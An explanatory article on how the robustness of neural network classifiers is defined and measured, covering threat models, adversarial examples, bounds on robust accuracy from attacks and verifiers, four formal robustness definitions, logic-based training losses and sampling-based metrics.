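# Measuring the robustness of neural networks in training, verification and deployment

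## Networks, perturbations and threat models

The robustness of a neural network is the degree to which its output stays correct when its input changes in small or expected ways. A network that recognises road signs should give the same answer for a stop sign in drizzle, seen through a scratched lens, or with two stickers on it. Good results on ordinary test images do not guarantee this. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that even on tasks where networks outperform people, an attacker who alters the inputs can often reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing.

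Robustness also has wider senses. A 2022 draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 25059 uses the word for how well an AI system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", as Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*. No experiment can cover every circumstance, so people who measure robustness use narrower definitions. A German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, separates adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs that somebody has altered to cause an error, from corruption robustness, which concerns noise, blur and shifts in the data between development and use. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025), in *A.I. Robustness*, found another general definition in the literature, insensitivity to errors in the model's own parameters. Most measurement work, however, concerns changes to the input.

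### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel for colour), usually rescaled so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small classifiers, including one for greyscale pictures of clothing. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 numbers. The first layer computes 100 weighted sums of these numbers and replaces every negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The second layer computes ten weighted sums of the 100 results, which are the scores for the ten kinds of garment. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the 79,400 weights used in the two layers.

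Adjustment needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on a given image. That number is the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. Write f_i(x) for the score of label i on input x. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

If y is the true label, the loss is L(x, y) = −ln p_y(x). A probability of 0.9 for the true label gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

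The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the loss changes as one quantity changes and the others stay fixed. In training, the quantities are the weights, and the training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient can also be computed for the pixels, with the weights fixed, to find how to change the image so that the loss rises.

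### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that the network gives a wrong output, usually by a change so small that a person would still give the original label. Some arithmetic shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose that, for the clothing classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel is 0.05 in size. Changing one pixel by 0.1 then moves the loss by 0.005, which is nothing. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1, each in the direction that raises the loss, moves it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, and a true-label probability of 0.9 drops to about 0.02. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by only 0.14. (The calculation treats the loss as a straight line over that distance, which is only roughly true.)

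Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, traces them to 1988 work on learning from malicious data and to 2004 attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and Biggio independently used gradients to construct them, and Szegedy's group, which worked on deep image classifiers, gave them their name.

### Distances and the ε-ball

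"Small" needs a measure. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one and δ = x′ − x the perturbation, that is, the list of changes to the individual numbers. Two measures of its size, or norms, dominate the field:

- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|, is the largest change to any single number;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²), is the ordinary straight-line distance.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest distance an altered input may lie from the original, and the ε-ball is the set of all inputs within that distance. In the ℓ∞ norm the ball is a box, because each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. In the ℓ2 norm it is round, and a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Altered images must also have valid pixel values, so Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*,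 include only points in the ball whose pixel values are between 0 and 1.

A perturbation budget can be interpreted only if its norm and pixel scale are known. For example, a budget of 8/255 is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Tjeng and colleagues used it as an ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it as an ℓ2 budget on the same photographs. The ℓ∞ budget allows every number to change by 8/255, which can move an image an ℓ2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. This is about 55 times the distance that the ℓ2 budget allows.

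The choice of ε also assumes that no change within the budget alters the right answer. This is false if ε is too large. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly for more than one class.

### The parts of a threat model

The ε-ball describes which changes an attacker may make. A full threat model also describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and effort. Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model, even where nobody expects a real attacker, because a claim of robustness without stated conditions is either impossible or trivial to refute.

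The set of allowed changes need not be a ball. In malware detection, an attacker may change a program by any amount, provided it remains harmful. For images, Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded changes a highly limited model of real threats, but defend their use because they are precisely defined and a network that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. However, withstanding norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness in those settings.

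*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines two common attacker goals in terms of C(x′), the label that the classifier assigns to x′. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y, meaning that the classifier assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y\*, a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the same network can appear much more robust when tested with targeted attacks. Sometimes one kind of error matters much more than another. For example, the maker of a virus scanner worries much more about malware that passes as harmless than about harmless files flagged as malware.

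NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, the principle that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. The assumption is also cautious, because a network that withstands every white-box attack under a given budget also withstands every black-box attack under that budget.

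Effort is the part of a threat model that authors most often leave vague. It covers the number of queries to the network, the number of steps in the search for a perturbation, and computing time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, object to artificial caps on computing power. A defence is not more robust than another just because an adversarial example takes ten seconds to produce against it instead of one. A cap on queries is easier to justify for a network behind a paid online service, because the operator can enforce it. The cap has to be tight, though, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST.

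All of this has to accompany any published figure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of two success rates that are both percentages but measure different risks. One is for an attack that plants a hidden trigger during training, and the other is for a patch that degrades performance on a task.

### Training, verification and deployment

Which measurements of robustness are worth making depends on whether a network is being trained, being verified or already deployed. This division into three phases comes from a paper that Casadio and colleagues presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2022. They found many notions of robustness in use, some explicit and some only implied by a training method, and proposed treating robustness as a mathematical property against which one can evaluate a network in all three phases.

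The weights change throughout training, and an engineer has to choose which ones to keep. There may be a hundred saved versions of the same network, so the engineer needs a robustness estimate to rank them. The estimate must be fast enough to compute repeatedly, and a moderate error in it does little harm as long as the ranking is right.

In verification, the weights are fixed, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that a property holds for all inputs in a region, for instance that every image in an ε-ball receives the correct label. It returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown". It normally analyzes the network as a mathematical function.

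After deployment, the object being measured is a running program. It does its arithmetic with rounding, in a particular number format and order, on particular hardware, and its inputs come from real cameras and users. Those inputs may differ from everything in the training and test sets, which is known as distribution shift. Measurement in this phase therefore concerns how the program behaves on the inputs it receives, and a proof about the function on test images covers only part of that behavior.

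### Why robust accuracy comes as a range

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. It is easy to compute by running the network on each input and counting the correct classifications. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives this standard definition for an ℓ∞ budget and notes that computing the exact value is in general intractable. Checking every allowed change is infeasible even if each number in a CIFAR-10 image can take only whole brightness steps. A budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers, so there can be about 10^3780 images to check for a single original.

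Random sampling can miss rare failures that an attacker may find quickly by searching for them. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure, so the results would almost always be the same as for a system that never fails.

Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack searches the ε-ball for a counterexample, an allowed input that the network mislabels. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a failed search does not prove that it is, since a better attack might succeed. So accuracy under attack, the share of images still classified correctly after a named attack, is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A verifier tries to prove that the network labels the whole ε-ball correctly. The network may still be robust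 on an image when the verifier finds no proof, so certified accuracy, the share of images with such a proof, is a lower bound.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and a network classifies 850 of them correctly. An attack breaks 300 of the 850, and 550 survive. A verifier proves 480 images robust. Robust accuracy then lies between 48% and 55%. The other 70 images are undecided: no attack has broken them and no proof covers them. In general, with N images, C classified correctly, B broken and P proved,

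P/N ≤ robust accuracy ≤ (C − B)/N.

The inequality holds only under three conditions. First, the verifier must be sound, which means that it never reports a false property as proved. If a bug produces false proofs, the lower bound is unreliable, and the percentages may not reveal the error. Comparing the two lists image by image can reveal it, because an image with a valid counterexample cannot also have a valid proof. Second, the attack and the verifier must use the same network, images, norm and ε. If the proofs use ε = 2/255 and the attacks use ε = 8/255, the two figures do not bracket the robust accuracy at either value. Third, each proof must concern the correct label, because a network can be stable around an image that it misclassifies.

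The table below shows how wide the range is in practice. The ℓ∞ results come from Tjeng and colleagues, and the ℓ2 results from Chiu and colleagues. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. Certified training minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss, and adversarial training trains the network on attacked images.

| Network and data | Budget | Proved robust | No counterexample found | Undecided |
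|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, certified training, MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0 |
| Same architecture, adversarial training, MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 92.79% | 95.79% | 3.00% |
| Fully connected network, certified training, MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 69.19% | 85.64% | 16.45% |
| CNN-A, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 24/255 | 49% | 55.5% | 6.5% |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 8/255 | 63.5% | 72.5% | 9% |
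| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, weaker verifier | ℓ2, 8/255 | 2.5% | 72.5% | 70% |

The range in the first row closes to a single value because Tjeng and colleagues used a complete verifier, which can prove every true property given enough time, and it finished on every image. In the next two rows, it reached its 1,200-second limit on some images and left them undecided. The two ConvLarge rows describe the same network, and changing only the verifier raises its certified accuracy from 2.5% to 63.5%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) makes the general point that certified accuracy depends on the verifier's precision as well as on the network, so a low figure may mean that the network is not robust or only that the verifier is imprecise.

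The upper bound can mislead as well. At the very large ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues found that one MNIST network had an exact robust accuracy of 51.02%. The network still classified 60.78% of the images correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps, and the best earlier proofs covered 37.51%. Both bounds were valid, but each was at least nine points off. The error is often smaller. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) corrected three known weaknesses of PGD, which changed accuracy under attack by 0.58 to 1.61 points on networks with certified training. In one case, the corrected figure was within 0.46 points of the proved bound.

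Even a closed range holds only for the images in the test set. Carlini and colleagues stress that such a proof covers specific examples and guarantees nothing about other inputs. An estimate of performance on new images of the same kind also has sampling error. Chiu and colleagues used the first 200 test images. At that sample size, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, as wide as the undecided share for CNN-A.

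## Four definitions of robustness and how they relate

Robust accuracy is the share of images for which the network gives the correct label to every input in the ε-ball. Researchers also use "robust" for other conditions, some of which don't involve the correct label. Casadio and colleagues identified four definitions by working out which condition each common training method aims at. A network can satisfy one definition and violate another on the same image with the same ε, so readers need to know which definition a robustness figure uses to interpret it.

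### The definitions in formulas

As before, x is the original image, y its true label, f_j(x) the score of label j and p_j(x) its probability. Write f(x) for the whole list of outputs, which may be scores or probabilities. Each definition sets a condition that every x′ in the ε-ball around x must meet:

- *classification robustness*, CR(ε): the true label has the highest score, so f_y(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j;
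- *strong classification robustness*, SCR(ε, η): the probability of the true label stays above a threshold, p_y(x′) > η;
- *standard robustness*, SR(ε, δ): the output changes by at most δ, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ;
- *Lipschitz robustness*, LR(ε, L): the output changes by at most L times as much as the input, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

Lipschitz robustness sets a tighter limit on the output change when the input change is smaller, but standard robustness does not. With L = 10, an input change of 0.1 may move the output by at most 1, and an input change of 0.01 by at most 0.1. Standard robustness with δ = 1 allows the output to move by up to 1 in both cases.

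Casadio and colleagues link classification robustness to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images under their original labels. They link standard robustness to adversarial training, but this pairing is debatable because adversarial training minimises the largest cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y(x′), in the ball. Keeping that loss below 0.65 throughout the ball is the same as keeping the probability of the true label above 0.52, which is strong classification robustness.

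### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If LR(ε, L) holds and x′ lies in the ball, then ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and therefore

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ ≤ εL.

Lipschitz robustness with constant L within distance ε implies standard robustness SR(ε, εL), but the converse fails. For example, a small ReLU network might output 50·max(0, t) − 50·max(0, t − 0.01), where t is the change in one pixel. The output rises to 0.5 at t = 0.01 and stays there. With ε = 0.1, the network satisfies standard robustness for δ = 1 but violates Lipschitz robustness for L = 10, which allows the output to change by only 0.1 at t = 0.01.

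Casadio and colleagues go further and say that some models with standard robustness have no Lipschitz robustness for any L. This is true if a model can be any function, since the square root, for example, becomes infinitely steep at zero. But a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it has a maximum slope. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) note in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* that such networks are always Lipschitz-continuous, which leaves only the question of how small L can be.

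Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is at least 0.5. The probabilities add up to 1, so when the true label has more than half, no other label can have a higher probability. Below 0.5 the implication can fail. With η = 0.4, for example, the true label could have a probability of 0.42 and a wrong label 0.45. Classification robustness doesn't imply strong classification robustness either. With ten classes, a true label at 0.30 has the highest probability if the other nine have about 0.08 each, but it falls below a threshold of 0.52.

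### Uncertain images

Neither of the two definitions that refer to the true label implies or follows from either of the two that refer to the size of the output change. Casadio and colleagues show this with a network that classifies handwritten digits and is given two images of a 7, one clear and one doubtful. In the table, δ is set to 0.1 for illustration, and each case involves one small perturbation.

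| Probability of "7" before | After | Label | Classification robustness | Standard robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | stays 7 | holds | holds |
| 85% | 45% | becomes 9 | violated | violated |
| 51% | 91% | stays 7 | holds | violated |
| 51% | 49% | becomes 9 | violated | holds |

Casadio and colleagues think standard robustness is right to treat a jump from 51% to 91% confidence after a little noise as a fault, and a slip from 51% to 49% as acceptable. Whether they are correct depends on how the output is used. A machine that sorts letters uses only the label, so the slip to 49% sends a letter to the wrong town. A system that refers every case below 60% confidence to a person would still refer the doubtful image after the slip, but would accept it after the jump to 91%.

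The disagreement disappears when the network is sure enough. Suppose that the true label leads every other label by more than 2δ on the original image, and that no single output changes by more than δ. Then, for every other label j,

f_y(x′) ≥ f_y(x) − δ > f_j(x) + δ ≥ f_j(x′),

and the label cannot flip. With a Lipschitz bound, the lead has to exceed 2Lε. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves a result of this kind, that accuracy and a local Lipschitz bound together give robust classification. It is also a practical way to certify a network. According to *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), a single Lipschitz bound for the whole network is enough for certification if the architecture suits it.

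Without the lead, standard and Lipschitz robustness don't measure whether a network classifies correctly. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the same scores satisfies standard robustness with δ = 0 and Lipschitz robustness with L = 0 on every image, because its output never changes. On ten equally common classes, it is right on 10% of images and fails classification robustness on the other 90%.

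Casadio and colleagues deliberately left the true label out of standard robustness. Their training loss has one term for accuracy and one for robustness, and if both used the true label, the robustness term would also penalise a network that is stable but wrong. A standard-robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with clean accuracy. Even then, the figure depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 changes no label, so accuracy and classification robustness stay the same, but every change in the scores becomes 100 times smaller.

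### Training with logical constraints

To train for any of these conditions, an engineer needs a loss that falls as the network gets closer to meeting it. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built a system that derives such a loss from a logical formula. It uses a few rules:

- t ≤ u becomes max(t − u, 0), the amount by which the inequality fails;
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses;
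- "A or B" becomes their product;
- a strict inequality adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are equal;
- for "not A", the system rewrites the formula until the negation is gone, so that "not t ≤ u" becomes u < t.

Losses are never negative, so a sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, and a product is zero if either is zero. The total loss is therefore zero exactly when the formula holds. For example, standard robustness becomes the loss max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − δ).

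Some translations of logic into numbers work poorly for training. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two numbers that both start at 0.2 and are required to equal 1. Under an older system, probabilistic soft logic, the gradient at that point is zero, so training cannot move. DL2's loss is the sum of the two distances from 1, which has a slope of −1 with respect to each number.

Because the formula covers every x′ in the ball, each training step first uses PGD to search the ball for an input that violates the condition, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss at that input. The search enforces the distance limit by moving any point that leaves the ball back to it. Fischer and colleagues chose this over adding the limit to the loss as another term, because when terms differ greatly in size, the optimiser tends to reduce only one of them. The full training loss is a weighted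 sum of the constraint loss and the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Strong classification robustness comes from the work of Fischer and colleagues, who wrote their robustness constraint as a minimum log-probability for the true label, with a threshold of 0.52. A log-probability is never positive, so 0.52 only makes sense as a probability, and Casadio and colleagues read it that way. They explain that DL2 needs this stronger condition because classification robustness uses argmax, which picks the label with the highest score and is not differentiable.

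That explanation is not convincing. "The true label has the highest score" is a set of plain comparisons, nine of them for ten classes, joined by "and". DL2 can translate each one, and apart from the penalty for ties the loss is

Σ_{j≠y} max(0, f_j(x′) − f_y(x′)).

If only one wrong label is ahead, by 0.5, the loss is 0.5 and has a usable gradient. Fischer and colleagues do this rewriting themselves in DL2's query language, which lets users search for inputs that receive a given label.

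DL2 training reportedly raised the share of Fashion-MNIST images (pictures of clothing) on which the robustness constraint held from 0% to 99.91% at ε = 0.3, with a clean accuracy of 92.93%. The 99.91% and the 92.93% cannot both be right if the constraint is the one in the paper. The ball around each image includes the image itself, so the constraint fails wherever the network mislabels the image, and it can hold on at most 92.93% of the test set. Either the experiment used a laxer condition, or the search for violations missed many of them, which is possible because the 99.91% comes from an attack rather than a proof.

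Flinkow and colleagues say that this kind of training gives almost no formal guarantees. They trained a small network on MNIST for standard robustness with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. The share of test images on which an attack found no violation rose from 0.49% to 92.38%, while accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. A loss based on fuzzy logic, which gives statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1, reached nearly the same share, 92.18%, but accuracy fell to 86.27%. The results therefore depend on how the condition is translated into a loss, as well as on the condition itself. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) says it is still unclear which logic suits this kind of training best.

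### What the verifier proved

Casadio and colleagues used DL2 losses to test whether the logical order of the definitions holds in trained networks. Their datasets were Fashion-MNIST and a reduced German traffic sign dataset with ten classes and 48 × 48 pixel greyscale images. For each dataset they trained one baseline network with cross-entropy alone and three more with an added constraint loss. The constants were ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10.

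The verifier was Marabou. To make verification feasible, the networks had 30 units in the first layer instead of 100, so each network for the clothing pictures had 23,820 weights. The table gives the percentage of 200 test images for which Marabou verified each condition.

| Data | Training | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
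| Fashion-MNIST | Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Strong classification | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | Lipschitz | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger condition makes a weaker one easier to prove, and they recommend Lipschitz training to anyone who wants to verify standard robustness. The networks did not reach the figures of 100% and 97% by giving the same output for every input. In the 100-unit versions, Lipschitz training lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points on clothing and raised it by 0.7 points on traffic signs.

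However, the choice of constants favours this conclusion. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz condition limits the output change to 1. The standard condition allowed a change of 10 in both training and the test, so the Lipschitz-trained network was trained to a limit at least ten times stricter than the one it was tested against. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have done just as well. To separate the effect of the condition's form from that of its strictness, one would have to train the standard network with δ = 1, or the Lipschitz network with L = 100, and run the same test.

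The evidence on strong classification robustness is much weaker. Casadio and colleagues say that training for it improves classification robustness slightly. The improvement is from 1.5% to 2.0% on Fashion-MNIST, or from three images to four, and from one image to two on traffic signs. Each row reports a single network, so differences this small could easily come from the random start of training. The logical argument may not apply here either, because it assumes that the outputs are probabilities. These networks ended by clipping their scores to the range from −100 to 100, because Marabou could not handle softmax. With such scores, the true label can score 0.52 while another label scores 5.

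Lipschitz training raised classification robustness far more, to 68 clothing images. Casadio and colleagues point out that their theory does not predict this. The reason may be that when scores move less, the top class keeps its lead on more images. The size of the leads also explains why the standard-trained clothing network was standard-robust on about two thirds of the images but classification-robust on only four. A score change of up to 10 is certain to preserve the label only if the lead is above 20.

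The column of zeros is the hardest to interpret. It could mean that every network, including those trained for Lipschitz robustness, has a slope above 10 somewhere near every image. It could also reflect the verifier, since Casadio and colleagues conclude that verifying Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible with tools like Marabou. In their attack experiments, the larger Lipschitz-trained clothing network withstood some attacks on the Lipschitz condition. The zeros could also result from how the query is written, because both sides of the inequality are zero at x′ = x, and a query that counts equality as a violation would reject every image. Reporting the smallest L that a verifier can prove for each image would be more informative than a pass rate at L = 10.

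The 65.8% entry does not fit the description of the experiment, because 131 of 200 images would be 65.5% and 132 would be 66%. It must be based on a different number of images.

The attack experiments, which used the 100-unit networks, partly support these relationships. Lipschitz-trained networks withstood attacks on both the standard and the Lipschitz condition better than standard-trained ones. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness, which is consistent with neither implying the other. Adversarial training gave the best defence against attacks on standard and strong classification robustness, but it reduced accuracy more (a drop of 8.9 points on traffic signs). Data augmentation made these small networks less robust than the baseline. It helped in an 18-layer network, but less than the other methods.

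### Why most benchmarks use classification robustness

Casadio and colleagues advise against classification robustness and its strong form because both can be impossible to satisfy. If two training images with different labels lie less than 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap, and an input in the overlap would need both labels. Standard robustness avoids this problem because the output can change gradually from one image to the other.

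This contradiction does not arise on the usual image benchmarks. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and found them far larger than the usual ε, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on those images. Ambiguous images remain a problem. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 still has a single label in the dataset, and classification robustness requires the network to assign that label to every point in the ball around it. Casadio and colleagues accept that the assumption behind classification robustness is usually valid.

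Flinkow and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, report that most verification work uses classification robustness. One reason to prefer it is that it has no second constant to choose. Casadio and colleagues also rate it the easiest of the four to interpret. They rate Lipschitz robustness the hardest, and ask what it would mean for the output probabilities to move at most twice as far as the pixels. Classification robustness also does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it can be used to compare networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual verifier query as one condition on the input and another on the output. Comparing scores fits this form, but the Lipschitz condition does not, because it relates the input distance to the output distance.

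The choice of definition is different for networks that don't assign inputs to classes. Flinkow and colleagues trained a network to steer a small gliding drone by shifting its centre of mass. The network outputs a position, so there is no label to preserve. They required Lipschitz robustness with L = 0.3 when the drone is near its intended path. With a fuzzy-logic loss, the share of test cases that withstood an attack rose from 0% to 93.75%, but the typical prediction error became six times as large.

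Even specialists switch between the definitions. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness as a bounded change in the output, but their sample specification for a digit classifier requires the correct label to keep the highest score. They report that, even for simple robustness properties, the property a network is trained for has sometimes differed from the one a verifier checks, and they propose a single specification language for training and verification. They also mention a compromise called confidence-based robustness, which allows unstable behaviour only for inputs close to the boundary between two classes. This definition could allow the drop from 51% to 49% and still rule out the drop from 85% to 45%, though Cordeiro and colleagues note that it complicates specification and verification.

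## Metrics based on proof, attack, sampling and distance

A definition of robustness sets a condition on the ball around one image. To score a whole network, an evaluator also has to decide how to check that condition. Casadio and colleagues use a separate metric for each of three questions: whether the condition holds, how easily an attacker can find a violation if it doesn't, and how often an ordinary user would run into one. The same network can score near 0% on one metric and near 100% on another.

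### Satisfaction, security and accuracy

Let x_1, …, x_N be the images and P(x′) the condition, for instance that the true label has the highest score at x′. Write 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The metrics are:

- *constraint satisfaction*, checked by proof: CSat = (1/N) Σ_i 1{P(x′) for every x′ in the ε-ball around x_i};
- *constraint security*, checked by attack: CSec = (1/N) Σ_i 1{P(A(x_i))}, where A(x_i) is the altered image that attack A returns;
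- *constraint accuracy*, checked by random sampling: CAcc = (1/N) Σ_i (1/n) Σ_k 1{P(x_ik)}, where x_i1, …, x_in are n points drawn uniformly from the ball around x_i.

The names of these metrics are not standard. Fischer and colleagues called the attack-based figure "constraint accuracy", so their 99.91% on Fashion-MNIST is a constraint security in the terms used here.

When P is classification robustness, constraint satisfaction is the exact robust accuracy. If a verifier leaves some images undecided, it gives only the share of images it has proved robust, which is the certified accuracy. Constraint security is accuracy under attack, provided that the attack returns the original image whenever the network already mislabels it. Otherwise, a perturbation might correct the label, and the image would count as secure.

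Satisfaction can never exceed security or accuracy. If P holds everywhere in a ball, it holds at the point the attack returns and at every sampled point, so the image scores 1 on all three metrics. Either security or accuracy can be the higher of the two. If one billionth of a ball violates P and PGD finds that region, the image scores 0 for security and almost certainly 1 for accuracy. If 30% of the ball violates P but misleading gradients steer PGD away from that region, the image scores 1 for security and about 0.7 for accuracy.

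An evaluator can restore the order by counting an image as broken if the attack or any random sample violates P. An image that passes this combined test has no failed samples, so the combined score cannot exceed the constraint accuracy. The combined score is also a tighter upper bound on satisfaction than the score from the attack alone.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, scored networks with two versions of the PGD attack and then with the verifier Marabou. They judged a training method partly by how well its networks' results under attack track what the verifier can prove. This is useful because an engineer who tunes a network on attack results wants them to predict what can be proved.

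### Why random sampling misses violations

By sampling, Casadio and colleagues measured a constraint accuracy of 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness. They called such figures deceptively high. Marabou proved standard robustness on only 0.5% of clothing images for the smaller baseline network, and PGD attacks found violations that sampling had missed.

As the first section explained for the clothing classifier, random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker with a budget of 0.1 raises the loss by 3.92 on a straight-line approximation. On the same approximation, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random amounts, puts the chance that a uniform sample raises the loss by even half as much below 1 in 10^42, which is too small for any realistic number of samples to overcome.

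The 98% figure is also suspicious because the clean accuracy of these networks on test images ranged from 83.5% to 94.5%. Most points close to a mislabelled image are mislabelled too, so the constraint accuracy for a condition on the true label should be near the clean accuracy. The formal definition averages over training images, where networks usually score higher, which may explain part of the excess. The clipped scores may explain more of it, because they let the true label pass the 0.52 threshold without having the highest score.

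### Probabilistic robustness

Sampling is the right tool if the aim is to learn how much of the ε-ball is safe. Probabilistic robustness measures this for one image:

PR(x) = P(C(x′) = y), where x′ is drawn from a distribution D over the ball.

To estimate it, one draws n points, counts the number k that the network mislabels, and reports 1 − k/n. When D is uniform, the average over all images is the constraint accuracy for classification robustness.

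The literature also contains the opposite count. Wang and colleagues describe an estimator by Webb and colleagues based on the margin

s(x′) = max_{j≠y} f_j(x′) − f_y(x′),

which is positive when a wrong label has the highest score and zero when it ties. The estimator is the share of samples with s(x′) ≥ 0. Although the survey lists it as probabilistic robustness, it measures failures, and a good network scores close to 0. Mangal and colleagues, who introduced the concept, had applied it to Lipschitz robustness. They draw pairs of inputs from the data distribution and require the Lipschitz condition to hold with at least a stated probability for pairs that lie close together.

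The precision of the estimate depends on the number of samples, not the number of pixels. If none of n samples fails, then with 95% confidence the network fails on less than about 3/n of the ball. For ten thousand samples, this bound is about 0.03%, and each sample requires only one run of the network.

Mangal and colleagues argued that networks are unlikely to satisfy the worst-case condition and verifiers are unlikely to prove it. The condition may also be stricter than an application requires, since a camera with a noisy sensor has no opponent searching for the worst noise pattern. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that tolerating errors on a small proportion of perturbations eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Its training algorithm for this weaker goal also needs considerably less computation than adversarial training.

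A network can score highly and still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one point. A ball that is 99.9999% safe still contains a vast number of counterexamples, and an attacker can follow a gradient to one. The estimate also depends on D, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the uniform distribution is a poor model of most natural disturbances. It changes every pixel independently, whereas blur, shadow and rain change neighbouring pixels together, so uniform samples almost never look like them. Many networks also score close to 100%, which makes them hard to rank.

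Probabilistic robustness can therefore replace worst-case robustness only where nobody chooses the perturbation and D matches the disturbances met in use. Otherwise it is a complement, and *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for training methods, also presents it that way. The benchmark was built because earlier work on training for probabilistic robustness used evaluation protocols that were not comparable. That work also rarely compared its methods with adversarial training, despite scattered reports that adversarial training raises probabilistic robustness too.

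### Distance to the nearest error

One can look for the largest ε at which the label is still safe, instead of fixing ε and checking the label. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call this the critical ε of an image, written ε\*. A proof for a ball of radius r shows that ε\* is at least r, and a counterexample at distance d shows that ε\* is less than d.

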